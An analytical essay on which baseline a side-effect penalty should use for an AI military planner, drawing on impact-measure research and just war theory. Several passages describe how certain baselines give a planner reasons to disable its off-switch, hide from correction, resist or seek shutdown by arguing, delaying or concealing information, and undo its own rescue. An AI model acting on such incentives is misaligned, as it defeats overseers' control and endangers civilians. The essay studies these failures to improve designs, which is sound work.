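# Which baseline a side-effect penalty should use in a war

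## What a side-effect penalty measures, and why war makes its baseline hard to choose

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's score when the system changes the world in ways that are not part of its task. AI safety researchers developed most of the existing proposals between about 2017 and 2020, often under the names "impact measure" and "impact regularizer". In their standard example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in its way. The designers want the robot to go round the vase, but they would rather not write a separate rule for every object in the house. They can instead penalize change in general, which requires a reference state, called the baseline, to measure the change against.

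War makes the baseline hard to choose because the peaceful world before the fighting is gone, people die whether or not the AI system acts, and any estimate of what would have happened otherwise depends on an enemy who is also making decisions. Designers could compare a plan's results with the world before the war, the world if the system had never acted, the world if it merely skipped its next step, or the outcome of another permissible course of action. They could also drop most of the comparison and count only the harm that the system itself causes. Philosophers of war, including Gregory Kavka, David Mellow, Thomas Hurka and Jeff McMahan, have argued over nearly the same choice for reasons unrelated to AI.

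### The costs an order leaves out

Suppose a commander tells a planner, meaning an AI system that proposes or chooses military plans, to open the road to a besieged town within four days. The order doesn't mention the bridge that three villages depend on, the substation that powers a hospital or the reservoir upstream. A human staff officer would infer from common knowledge that most of these should be spared. A planner that ranks plans by the stated aim alone gives no weight to sparing them. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a 2016 warning by Dario Amodei and colleagues that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may amount to indifference about the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

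Armed forces already use AI for this kind of staff work. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes. The AI's solutions were rated 97 percent viable and the humans' 48 percent, where "viable" meant that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and force composition. The vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, and the trial lasted only two weeks. In March 2025 Defense One (2025) reported a contract for Thunderforge, a system meant to help two U.S. commands with campaign development and strategic assessment. In June 2026 the Department of War announced software agents that turn intelligence into options for commanders within seconds and leave people to select targets (*DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle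 Management and Targeting*). A month later the Army tried out an experimental planner called COA-GPT at a large exercise in California. Its programme manager said that communicating intent clearly to machines was a major scientific hurdle (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

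None of these public accounts mentions a side-effect penalty. The Agent Network announcement promises attention to "the reduction of collateral risk" but does not explain how the software would measure it. In *IFPV* (2026), a published research design for operational planning, one module rates each candidate route by expected success, loss and time, with no separate entry for harm outside the mission. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the targeting systems now in use serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Larry Lewis, a former U.S. government adviser on civilian harm, said in the same article that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so do not get them. The lack of any public mention is still weak evidence about secret systems. *Architecture of an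 AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) notes that armed forces disclose too little for outsiders to judge how far this software has come, and a classified planner could contain a term for unwanted damage.

### The penalty formula

Designers could try to write the missing costs into the order one by one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this tends to fail. They split what a designer wants into a part about the task and a part about everything else. The task part is fairly easy to write down, because the designer built the system for that task. The other part would have to cover everything that might happen along the way. They trace the difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969: to predict the result of an action,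 one has to state what will change and also what will stay as it was. A side-effect penalty is a rough substitute for the part nobody can write out in full. Its general form is:

score = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

Suppose a kitchen robot is told to make an omelette. The specified reward is the points it earns for an omelette on the plate. The baseline state is the kitchen with which the designers compare the real one, such as the kitchen as it would be at the same moment if the robot had stood still all morning. The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the two kitchens into a single number, and a smashed vase adds much more to it than broken eggs or a dirty pan. The last term, λ (the Greek letter lambda), is a number of zero or more that sets how heavily side effects count against the task reward. If λ is zero, the robot ignores side effects.

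Suppose the omelette is worth 10 points, λ is 1, and breaking the eggs counts as a deviation of 2. A vase stands on the shortest way to the fridge. Walking through it would save time worth half a point but add a deviation of 3. The robot's best course is to break the eggs and walk round the vase, which scores 10 − 2 = 8. Breaking the eggs and walking through the vase scores 10.5 − 5 = 5.5, and staying in its corner scores 0.

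*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the vase and the omelette to argue for a penalty rather than a ban. A ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted one. Victoria Krakovna, the paper's first author, later said on the podcast AXRP that a side effect is an impact that is unnecessary for the objective. By that definition, breaking the eggs is not a side effect, but the paper's formula penalizes it anyway. The robot breaks the eggs only because the omelette is worth more than the penalty.

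### Two ways to measure deviation

Most of the technical work has gone into d. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a measure called relative reachability, which counts only lost options. The reachability of a state is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how easily the agent could still bring that state about. It is 1 for the state the agent is already in, 0 for a state it can never reach, and it falls with each step needed in between: at a discount of 0.9 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.35. The measure takes every possible state, compares its reachability from the baseline with its reachability from the actual state, keeps the decreases, sets the increases to zero and averages the result:

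d = average over all states s of max(reachability of s from the baseline − reachability of s from the actual state, 0)

When the robot smashes the vase, the score for every arrangement of the house with an intact vase drops to zero, so the deviation is large. If it moves the vase to another shelf, most arrangements are only a few steps further away, so the deviation is small. If it frees a jammed drawer, it gains options and loses no points. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline. It reached its maximum whenever the agent could not, so breaking one vase brought the same penalty as breaking a hundred.

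Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues introduced, counts any change in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, in either direction. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it is not supposed to pursue. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could do after a proposed action and how well it could do after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the absolute differences:

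penalty = sum over auxiliary goals of |attainable value after the action − attainable value after doing nothing|

The agent then divides this sum by its total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, so the goals' arbitrary units do not matter. The penalty also applies when an agent becomes more capable. Turner and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent whose operators are about to switch it off for correction. By hiding, it would keep the ability to pursue nearly all its goals, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalise it for this. The same reasoning applies to a planner that takes over a civilian telephone network. It loses no options and gains many, so attainable utility preservation penalises it, while relative reachability may not.

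Neither measure accounts for what people value. Relative reachability counts a death only as the loss of all the states in which that person is alive, and it counts the loss of a vase the same way. Krakovna conceded on AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and free of human values, and suggested that designers might give some options more weight than others. Lindner and colleagues likewise want deviation measures to distinguish harmful effects from neutral and good ones. In a war, a measure is of no use to a commander unless it distinguishes a ruined depot from a ruined hospital.

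Both measures were tested in gridworlds, simulated worlds of a few dozen squares in which an agent pushes boxes or lifts objects off a conveyor belt. In one experiment, a box blocked the agent's way, and relative reachability gave a higher penalty for pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck, than for pushing it aside. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly drawn auxiliary goals were enough. Their simplest version, which looked only one step ahead, failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, judged that such measures still apply only to relatively simple environments like these, largely because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. A planner at war can observe only a small part of that state, and some of what it observes has been falsified.

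Newer work on side effects instead counts unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of 2,211 runs, the model made a change the user had not authorised, such as forwarding one of two similar messages without asking which was meant. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for the best model to 25.9 percent for the worst, although the models completed their tasks about equally often. So the problem persists beyond the earlier gridworld experiments. But the test compares the model's changes with a list of permitted ones and does not measure how severe the consequences are. Armed forces have similar lists in their rules of engagement and no-strike lists. Such a list can exclude a plan, but a planner also needs a baseline to rank two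 permitted plans by the damage that would follow from each.

### From the kitchen to the war

The AI safety literature offers three main baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it stood when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this step, given everything that has already happened.

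For a kitchen robot, the first two baselines differ only slightly. At night, with nobody about, nothing in the kitchen moves unless the robot moves it, so the room is the same after an hour of inaction as it was at the start. The room is also in good order. Lindner and colleagues, following work by Rohin Shah and others, argue that a general penalty on change makes sense because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. Doing nothing in the kitchen is harmless, and the robot can safely use it as the baseline.

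A planner in front of the besieged town has no such zero point. If it does nothing, the shelling goes on, and two armies have arranged the surroundings to suit themselves rather than the people who live there. Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline carries an assumption about how the world came to serve people's purposes. For the starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the initial state already serves them. For the inaction baseline, it is that the processes under way at the start serve them. For the stepwise baseline, it is that those processes also keep adjusting to what the agent does, as people adjust to a robot in their house. In a war, the enemy's army is one of the processes that adjust to the agent.

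Lindner and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem in driving. A cleaning robot can stop at any moment, but a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. If the AI system takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving at speed in the starting state. They suggest that experts could write a policy known to be safe and use it as the baseline, but they acknowledge that this takes time, is not always feasible, and leaves an open problem for every task that needs continuous control. Everyone would accept slowing down and pulling over as a fallback for a car, but it is hard to name a military equivalent. A ceasefire needs the enemy's consent, and a withdrawal may hand the town to the people shelling it.

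War also changes which actions count as typical. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks, from atypical ones. Moving about is typical, while "discharging onboard weaponry" is their example of an atypical action. They remark that a penalty that prevents atypical actions does little to hamper an agent's normal work. That is true of a household robot, but using weapons is part of a military planner's normal work, and the consequences of each use depend on the enemy's choices. Lindner and colleagues write that in any environment this sensitive to an agent's typical actions, a large λ makes the agent do nothing, and a small λ can let serious harm pass unnoticed among changes that hardly matter.

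### Proportionality as an older form of the comparison

Just war theory, the traditional theory of the morality of war, already limits harm through proportionality, the requirement that the harm a war or an attack causes not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves. Thomas Hurka, in *Proportionality and Necessity*, describes two levels at which the theory applies this requirement. A war as a whole is wrong if its destruction is out of proportion to its relevant benefits. An act within a war is wrong if the harm it does, especially to civilians, is out of proportion to its military benefits. The theory also includes a condition of necessity, which forbids harm when a less harmful course would have secured the same benefits.

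A side-effect penalty covers both necessity and proportion by subtracting a single term from the reward. The robot that walks round the vase meets something like the necessity condition, since it can reach the fridge without breaking the vase. It breaks the eggs because the omelette is worth them, which is a judgement of proportion. In the military case, the good achieved replaces the specified reward, the harm replaces the deviation, and the judgement of what is "excessive" replaces λ.

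The resemblance is limited because just war theory does not count all effects equally. Hurka argues that some benefits do not count, so a war does not become proportionate because bored soldiers will enjoy it or because it will end a recession. Harm that an act directly causes weighs more than the benefits it produces. It also matters how a harm came about, particularly whether other people's choices contributed to it. Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation make none of these distinctions.

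Both do need a baseline, and one of Hurka's examples shows how much depends on it. A war to remove a brutal dictator will kill 10,000 civilians in the dictator's country, but the regime will kill 100,000 if the dictator stays in power. Hurka counts this as a net saving of 90,000 lives, because he takes the effects of a war to be the difference between the world with the war and the world without it. Compared with the country on the eve of the invasion, when all these people were still alive, the same war is a loss of 10,000 lives. The two results differ by the 100,000 people the regime would have killed, and that figure is the less certain one, because investigators can count the people a war has killed but not those a deposed dictator would have killed. Hurka then asks what the world without the war should include, since the simplest answer, whatever the nation would have done instead, gives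 the wrong verdict in some cases.

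## The world before the war as the baseline

A designer can measure every plan against the country as it stood on the last day of peace. This is the starting-state baseline, except that it starts on that day instead of the day someone switched the planner on. Most people asked to describe the world without the war would describe the world before it, and this baseline is the easiest of the candidates to explain to a commander or a court.

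### Why start from peace

People can check a prewar baseline against records. The land registry lists who owned which house, the census gives the population of each village, the power company knows which substation fed the hospital, and old satellite images show the bridge standing. If the baseline is instead what would have happened without a given plan, the designer has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on what the enemy would have done.

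Using the pre-war baseline also avoids treating violence as normal. By the second winter of a siege, people in a town may expect shelling to kill forty of them a day. A baseline taken from that winter already includes the shelling, so a plan that lets it continue appears to change nothing. Measured against the last day of peace, a death in the second winter counts as much as the first death of the war. Any limit on the total harm of a war would need a running count that starts from the pre-war baseline.

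It is also the only baseline that captures everything people have lost. Suppose a woman in the besieged town has lost her windows to the defenders' artillery, her savings to looters and her brother to an enemy shell. The natural reference for her total losses is her life before the war. To find the losses the defenders caused, we have to compare her life now with what it would have been with the looters and the enemy's guns but without the defenders, and the difference is the windows. A relief agency needs to know her total losses, but a penalty meant to restrain the defenders' planner seems to need only the losses they caused, and most of the trouble with this baseline comes from that mismatch.

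Another argument for using the prewar world as the baseline draws on AI research. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If villagers built a bridge where they needed to cross, its position is evidence of what they want, and nobody has to write that down. The same inference from a street after a month of shelling would treat the craters as something the residents wanted.

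### A frozen peace and a projected one

"The world before the war" can mean the world as it was on the last day of peace, or the world as it would be today if that peace had continued. The first is the one in the records, but Turner and colleagues point out that a starting-state baseline can penalize normal changes in the world, such as the moving hands of a clock. This hardly matters over an hour in a kitchen. But over a three-year war, children grow up, old people die of natural causes and fields go through three harvests, and a planner would lose points for all of it.

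The projected version avoids this fault. The children would be three years older in peace as well, so their age doesn't count as a deviation. The projection also includes losses that the frozen version misses, such as a clinic that the health ministry would have opened in the second year. But no archive contains the projection, so somebody has to construct it.

International lawyers have experience choosing a baseline, because a state that breaks international law must make good the damage, which has to be measured against something. The leading statement is the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Factory at Chorzów (Merits)* (1928). Poland had taken over a German-owned nitrate factory in Upper Silesia on 3 July 1922, in breach of a convention between the two countries. Germany claimed 58.4 million Reichsmarks for the factory's value on that day, plus 6 percent interest until judgment.

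The court held that compensation need not be limited to the factory's value on the day of the seizure plus interest. A state would owe roughly that much for a lawful purchase, so the limit would make an unlawful seizure financially indistinguishable from a lawful purchase. Reparation must instead "reestablish the situation which would, in all probability, have existed" without the illegal act. This is the projected version, and the judges saw how hard it would be to apply. They asked experts to estimate the factory's value in 1922 and its probable profits since. They also asked for its present value on two separate assumptions, that it had stayed much as it was in 1922 or that it had developed like comparable plants under the same management. The judges admitted that the second assumption was hypothetical, but they found it tolerable because a sister factory at Piesteritz, in Germany, had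 kept operating and provided evidence of normal development. They would not compensate losses they considered contingent and indeterminate, such as the discoveries one of the companies might have made if it had kept a larger field for its experiments.

A country at war has no undisturbed counterpart that designers could compare it with. Even its neighbours are affected, because the war disrupts their trade and sends refugees into their towns.

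### What the standard became in Congo

Ugandan troops fought unlawfully in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from August 1998 until June 2003. The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) settled what Uganda owed for it, nearly two decades later, on the same principle of full reparation. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2023), a note on the case in the American Journal of International Law, gives the awards, which were far below what Congo had asked for:

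| Damage | Congo's claim (at least) | Award |
|---|---|---|
| To persons | $4,350 million | $225 million |
| To property | $240 million | $40 million |
| To natural resources | $1,044 million | $60 million |
| To the economy as a whole | $5,714 million | nothing |

The awards come to about 3 percent of the claims. For deaths, injuries and looted minerals, the judges were fairly lenient about proof. They did not ask for the name of every victim, and they set a single global sum for each kind of damage. They accepted that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths, far fewer than published estimates of everyone the war killed. Ventura, in an introductory note with the same title, adds that a global sum is permissible even if it probably falls short of the damage people suffered.

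The claim for damage to the whole economy came closest to a pure comparison with continued peace, and the judges awarded nothing for it. Two experts from the University of Kinshasa used an econometric model to estimate how much the war cost the country. Uganda's own experts, Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, criticized the model's assumptions, and the judges found that the study showed general trends but was not reliable enough for an award. The judges required a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between Uganda's conduct and the loss. According to the journal note, probably few claimants could ever prove such a link for society-wide damage, and the judges were stricter here than with equally speculative claims about people and property.

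The baseline under the Chorzów standard is what would have followed without one illegal act, so even a perfect model would not always produce a peacetime baseline. Without Poland's act, the factory at Chorzów would have kept operating in peace. In Congo, several armies and many irregular groups were fighting, so removing Uganda's acts would still leave a war among the others. The judges made much the same point when they wrote that Uganda's conduct was "not the only relevant cause" of what happened. The law of reparation therefore supports a peacetime baseline only where the wrongdoer's act ended the peace. It gives even less support to penalizing one participant for the whole difference between peace and war.

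The International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for other people's violence only in Ituri, a district that Uganda occupied. The court had already found in 2005 that Uganda was responsible for failing to prevent abuses there, even by rebel groups acting on their own account. That liability rests on control of the territory and the duties that come with it. A planner whose side is outside the town, trying to get in, has no such control.

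The standard also applies to the wrongdoer. If the planner works for a country defending itself against an aggressor, the aggressor owes the difference between the actual country and the peaceful one. Subtracting that difference from the defender's score penalises the defender for harm the aggressor is responsible for.

### When the planner loses points for the enemy's shells

Suppose the designers do it anyway. If they count only civilian deaths, the penalty against the pre-war baseline is:

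penalty = λ × (deaths the planner's side causes + deaths everyone else causes)

People who died before the planner started add the same amount to every plan's penalty, so only later deaths can affect its choice. In the besieged town, the shelling kills 40 residents a day and will stop when the road opens, and the order allows four days. An assault through the suburb opens the road in two days, and the planner's side kills 50 civilians on the way. A longer route takes the full four days and kills 10. With λ at 1, the penalty is 80 + 50 = 130 points for the suburb and 160 + 10 = 170 for the longer route. The planner chooses the suburb, where its own side kills five times as many people, because the penalty counts deaths from enemy shelling the same as deaths its own side causes.

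Plenty of commanders would make the same choice, and it does save 40 lives. That is the best defence of this baseline in war, because the residents don't care whose shell it was. But the penalty was supposed to restrain how the planner carries out its order, and here it acts as an additional order to reduce the suffering of the war by any means whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. If the task were only to guard a supply depot, and the enemy were killing villagers in a valley 200 kilometres away, the same formula would give the planner a reason to send the guards there, though whether it did so would depend on λ.

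AI researchers call this interference. The agent stops events it did not cause, only because they move the world away from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues built a test for it. A dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent has to reach a certain square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty leaves the dish alone. A starting-state penalty can make it knock the dish off, because the sushi was uneaten at the start. As Krakovna explained to Filan (2021), such a penalty does not separate the agent's effects from other events, so the agent would receive the same penalty whether the person ate the sushi or the agent destroyed it.

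The wartime equivalent of the meal is any decision by civilians that takes them further from their old lives. Once the road is open, some families will leave to live with relatives abroad. They were at home on the last day of peace, so each family that settles elsewhere makes it harder to bring back the town with all its old residents. The planner can therefore reduce its penalty by closing the road it has just opened. Nobody would want that, and unlike the assault on the suburb, closing the road would save no lives.

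Projecting the peace forward doesn't help much. The penalty then leaves out the movement of clock hands and the people who would have emigrated anyway, but it still counts the shelling and the families who left because of it, since neither would have happened if peace had continued. The Chorzów judges could accept this because they were deciding what was owed after the event. A planner uses the formula while it is still choosing its actions, so it will look for whatever lowers the total.

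Krakovna told Filan that in the sushi test, the older deviation measure did not reward knocking the dish off the belt. That measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, and the exact starting arrangement was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty never changed. The last day of peace is also out of reach, so a planner using that measure with a pre-war baseline would receive the maximum penalty from the first minute and could then flatten the town without increasing it. The pre-war baseline therefore needs a measure that registers degrees of loss.

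### Orders to stop

A baseline also affects how an agent responds to people who want to switch it off. Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without gaining a reason to shut itself down, but a starting-state baseline penalizes it for accepting, because the agent is running at the start. Suppose its abilities to pursue its various auxiliary goals add up to 100 at that point. After a shutdown the sum is zero, and the agent is penalized for the full loss of 100 even though its operators chose the shutdown. If it disables the switch, the sum stays near 100 and it receives almost no penalty. Comparing with the current state has the same effect. The agent is running now and could avoid the shutdown, so letting it happen counts as a very large change.

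In a war, the counterpart of the off-switch is an order to stand down, a ceasefire, or demobilization, each of which leaves the planner with fewer units to direct. If the baseline is the state of the world on the day the designers deployed the planner, in mid-war, then a truce reduces its abilities and lowers its score, so it will tend to favour plans that keep the brigades in the field. Using the last day of peace as the baseline removes this incentive. The planner was not running that day and the brigades were in barracks, so a shutdown brings the world closer to the baseline.

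Enemy shelling can still give the planner a reason to resist or seek shutdown. Suppose headquarters wants to replace it with a human staff, which will need seven days to open the road instead of two. At 40 deaths a day, the five-day delay means 200 more deaths. If the planner's score keeps counting after shutdown, it loses 200 points by obeying, so it has a reason to argue, delay or conceal information. If the score stops at shutdown, the planner loses points for each further day of shelling only while it is running, so it has a reason to get itself replaced. Headquarters may have good grounds for the replacement that the planner can't see, for instance that it has been misreading the enemy's positions. A designer who keeps this baseline would therefore need a separate rule that the planner must always obey an order to stop, whatever the effect on its score.

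### When the peace led to the war

Using the prewar world as the baseline assumes that it is worth returning to, even though the aggressor's army was intact and the border was undefended just before the war. Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that a just war should aim at something more secure than the status quo ante bellum, the state of affairs before the war, because that state had proved vulnerable to attack.

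In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka argues that a state may not start a war just to disarm a neighbour, but that disarmament becomes a legitimate aim once the neighbour has committed aggression. Many people believe that the Allies were right to disarm Germany and Japan after reversing their conquests, and that the 1991 coalition would have been justified in continuing into Iraq after liberating Kuwait to destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Hurka treats deterrence similarly. He suspects that recovering a few remote, thinly populated islands may not have been enough to justify the Falklands War, and that deterring future aggressors may have done more to make it proportionate. He also notes that many people counted ending the Taliban's oppression as a further benefit of the 2001 war in Afghanistan, though not as a sufficient reason to fight it.

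Each of these results is a deviation from a frozen pre-war baseline. Attainable utility preservation, which counts changes in either direction, could penalize a planner for leaving an aggressor disarmed or a population freer than before. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it penalizes the population's liberation less, but it still penalizes destroying the arsenal because the states in which the arsenal exists become harder to reach. A commander can address this by including disarmament in the order, so that the reward for it offsets the penalty. This only works for improvements that someone thinks to request. The planner still has a reason to reverse any others and restore the pre-war conditions, including whatever made the war likely.

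Hurka first suggests a slightly different baseline, which he calls the simplest. It is whatever the nation would have done if it had not fought or, better, if the just cause for the war had never arisen. This removes the aggression from the baseline as well as the response to it. In his example of the dictator, the regime would kill nobody if the cause had never arisen. The war is then 10,000 lives worse than the baseline, and staying out is 100,000 lives worse. A planner that compares the two penalties still prefers the war by 90,000 lives, which is the saving Hurka counts. A judge who asks only whether the war leaves people better off than the baseline would forbid it, because 10,000 more people die. Hurka can hardly want that verdict. He may not have had the enemy's conduct in mind, since his next two examples are both about what the nation itself would otherwise do, either fight a worse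 war or spend the money at home.

The suggestion doesn't give a planner a single baseline, because there are many ways for a cause of war not to arise. The neighbour's army might have stayed in barracks with its arsenal intact, the neighbour might have disarmed ten years earlier, or the two governments might have settled their border dispute. A plan that destroys the arsenal is a large deviation from the first of these worlds and hardly any from the second. The designer has to pick one, and can't use the census or the land registry to decide which.

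## Doing nothing as the baseline

Designers who reject the pre-war baseline can instead use the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the planner had done nothing from the start. The enemy shells the besieged town in both the actual world and the baseline, so the penalty excludes deaths that the planner neither causes nor prevents and counts only the difference the planner makes.

### Paying only for the difference

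With this baseline, the planner guarding a supply depot no longer has a reason to send its guards to the distant valley where the enemy is killing villagers. The villagers would also die if the planner did nothing, so the penalty for keeping the guards at the depot is zero. Krakovna and colleagues found the equivalent in their sushi test, where agents with an inaction baseline almost always left the dish on the belt, whichever deviation measure they used.

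In philosophy, Mellow (2006) similarly argues in *Counterfactuals and the Proportionality Criterion* that nobody can assess a war's proportionality without comparing the war with what would otherwise have happened. Mellow cites Hurka's remark that the number of civilians killed on September 11 is not the number to weigh in judging the war in Afghanistan, since they were already dead.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a strict version. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. The AI estimates how likely each possible description of the world is if it is on, and how likely the same description is if it never was. In one of their formulas, the penalty is the largest gap between the two:

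penalty = max over descriptions of |P(description if the AI is on) − P(description if it was never on)|

Suppose the description covers only whether the hospital has power next week. If the chance is 95 percent without the planner and 70 percent with it, the penalty is the difference, 0.25. A real description would cover millions or billions of features. "Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" gives the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. The list is meant to be so long and varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing something on it.

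One worry is that this baseline is too lenient, since a death that occurs while the AI does nothing does not count against it. Krakovna replied to a similar question that a baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what ought to happen. If designers never deploy a system and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the system's impact. The purpose of the baseline is to filter out effects the agent did not cause, and deciding what ought to happen would require human judgement in each new environment.

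This is a good reply for the besieged town, because the order already includes the duty to save the residents and the planner earns its reward by opening the road. It is weaker for duties that nobody wrote down. A planner that learns of an attack on a village outside its area incurs no penalty for not warning the village, because the village gets no warning in the baseline either.

### Three ways to do nothing

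In a gridworld, doing nothing is one of the actions the agent can choose, and Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. At a military headquarters, doing nothing could mean at least three things.

The human staff might carry on without the planner. This is closest to Armstrong and Levinstein's version, though they note in a footnote that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again. A headquarters at war would try again within the hour, so the baseline would soon include a planner. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that designers could adapt other techniques to make the AI ignore these later attempts.

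Doing nothing could also mean that the planner is installed but produces no output. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give an empty string of text as an example of an output that counts as doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs slightly from never deploying the agent, because its presence alone can influence its surroundings. In an army the difference could be large. Once officers rely on a planner, headquarters may move half of them to other jobs. If the planner then stops producing output mid-campaign, the remaining officers have to take over a plan they did not write.

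The third possibility is that the forces stop fighting. Suppose that, during a 30-day period, shelling kills 40 residents a day until the road opens. The human staff would need seven days to open it and would kill 20 civilians in the process. If the planner stopped producing output, the staff would need another five days.

| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Road opens after | Civilian deaths in 30 days |
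|---|---|---|
| The human staff carry on without the planner | 7 days | 280 + 20 = 300 |
| The planner falls silent | 12 days | 480 + 20 = 500 |
| The forces stop fighting | never | 1,200 |

The planner's assault through the suburb leads to 130 deaths and its longer route to 170. If the designers subtract the baseline's deaths from the plan's, the result for the suburb is 40 fewer deaths than for the longer route, whichever baseline they use, so the baseline does not affect which of the two the planner chooses. The baseline matters when the deviation measure treats gains and losses differently, or when someone asks whether a plan is acceptable at all.

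A third plan levels the suburb with artillery. It opens the road in one day and kills 1,000 civilians, for a total of 1,040 deaths. Suppose the measure ignores gains, as relative reachability does, and counts only deaths above the baseline. With λ at 1, the artillery plan's penalty is 740 points if the baseline is the human staff carrying on, and 540 if it is the planner falling silent. If the baseline is the forces stopping fighting, the penalty is zero, and the planner has no reason to prefer either of the less destructive plans.

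Two of these meanings have counterparts in the ethics of war. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan assesses proportionality by comparing an act of defence with doing nothing to prevent the threatened harm, which means submission or, when a third party needs help, nonintervention. This corresponds to the meaning in which the forces stop fighting. In McMahan's example, a person who can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the pincher has to put up with the pinch. McMahan reports that Gregory Kavka, in a 1991 article on the Gulf War, proposed comparing the war with whatever the state would most likely do if it did not go to war. For a headquarters without its planner, Kavka's baseline would usually be the human staff carrying on.

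A human staff that opens the same road more slowly is another means to the same end, so comparing the planner with that staff mainly tests what McMahan calls necessity, or whether the planner's way is needlessly harmful. Only the comparison with a halt tests proportionality, or whether the road is worth fighting for.

Even philosophers who favour a do-nothing baseline do not always distinguish these meanings. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, describes it as doing nothing, or as carrying on as one would have "had there been no just cause". A state that had been selling fuel to the aggressor would stop under the first description and continue under the second. McMahan observes that a state that does not fight is always doing something else, and that it could be doing indefinitely many things.

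### When the default is a disaster

When doing nothing would lead to a disaster, as in the highway crash, the penalty also leaves out every smaller harm that the disaster would have included. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would result in a crash. The agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Similarly, if the town would have burned down without the planner, the planner gets no penalty for wrecking the hospital's generator on the way in.

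They suggest replacing inaction with a better default, such as following the road, but add that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. In a war, the nearest equivalent is the plan the human staff would have used. The generator survives under that plan, so the planner is penalized for its loss. This seems to me the best reason to choose the human staff over the other two meanings, although the designers would then have to predict a plan that nobody has written.

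If the deviation measure counts changes in both directions, a disastrous baseline causes the opposite problem, because the planner is penalised for preventing the disaster. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a laser that could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, since an Earth that survives is very different from the one that would have existed without the AI. In the siege, 1,200 people die if the forces stop fighting. Measured against that baseline, the assault through the suburb is a deviation of 1,070 and levelling the suburb is a deviation of only 160, so the plan that kills more people gets the lower penalty.

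They offer a way round this for the asteroid. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one of the laser's two coordinates, and each is designed to care only about worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds anyway, so each AI can supply the right number without changing anything it cares about. When both are on, the laser hits. This fails if either AI can see that the other is running, and planners that share a picture of the battlefield would see it at once. A commander could more simply set the reward for saving the town high enough to outweigh the penalty. That protects the rescue the commander asked for, but any other rescue is still penalised.

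### Giving back the town

Even a sufficient reward may not keep the town safe afterwards. The inaction baseline gives an agent an incentive for offsetting, which means undoing its own effects to bring the world back towards the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step.

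Every version that penalized changes in both directions behaved this way. Versions that penalized only the permanent loss of options did not, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so drew no penalty. Some versions that penalized only losses still failed when they counted a delay in reaching other states as a loss.

Now suppose the order rewards the planner once, when the road opens, and the baseline is a world in which the siege continues. After a few days, each further day of quiet widens the gap between the actual world and the baseline by 40 deaths. If the penalty counts deaths prevented as well as deaths caused, the planner can stop the gap from growing, without losing its reward, by withdrawing the garrison and letting the enemy close the road again.

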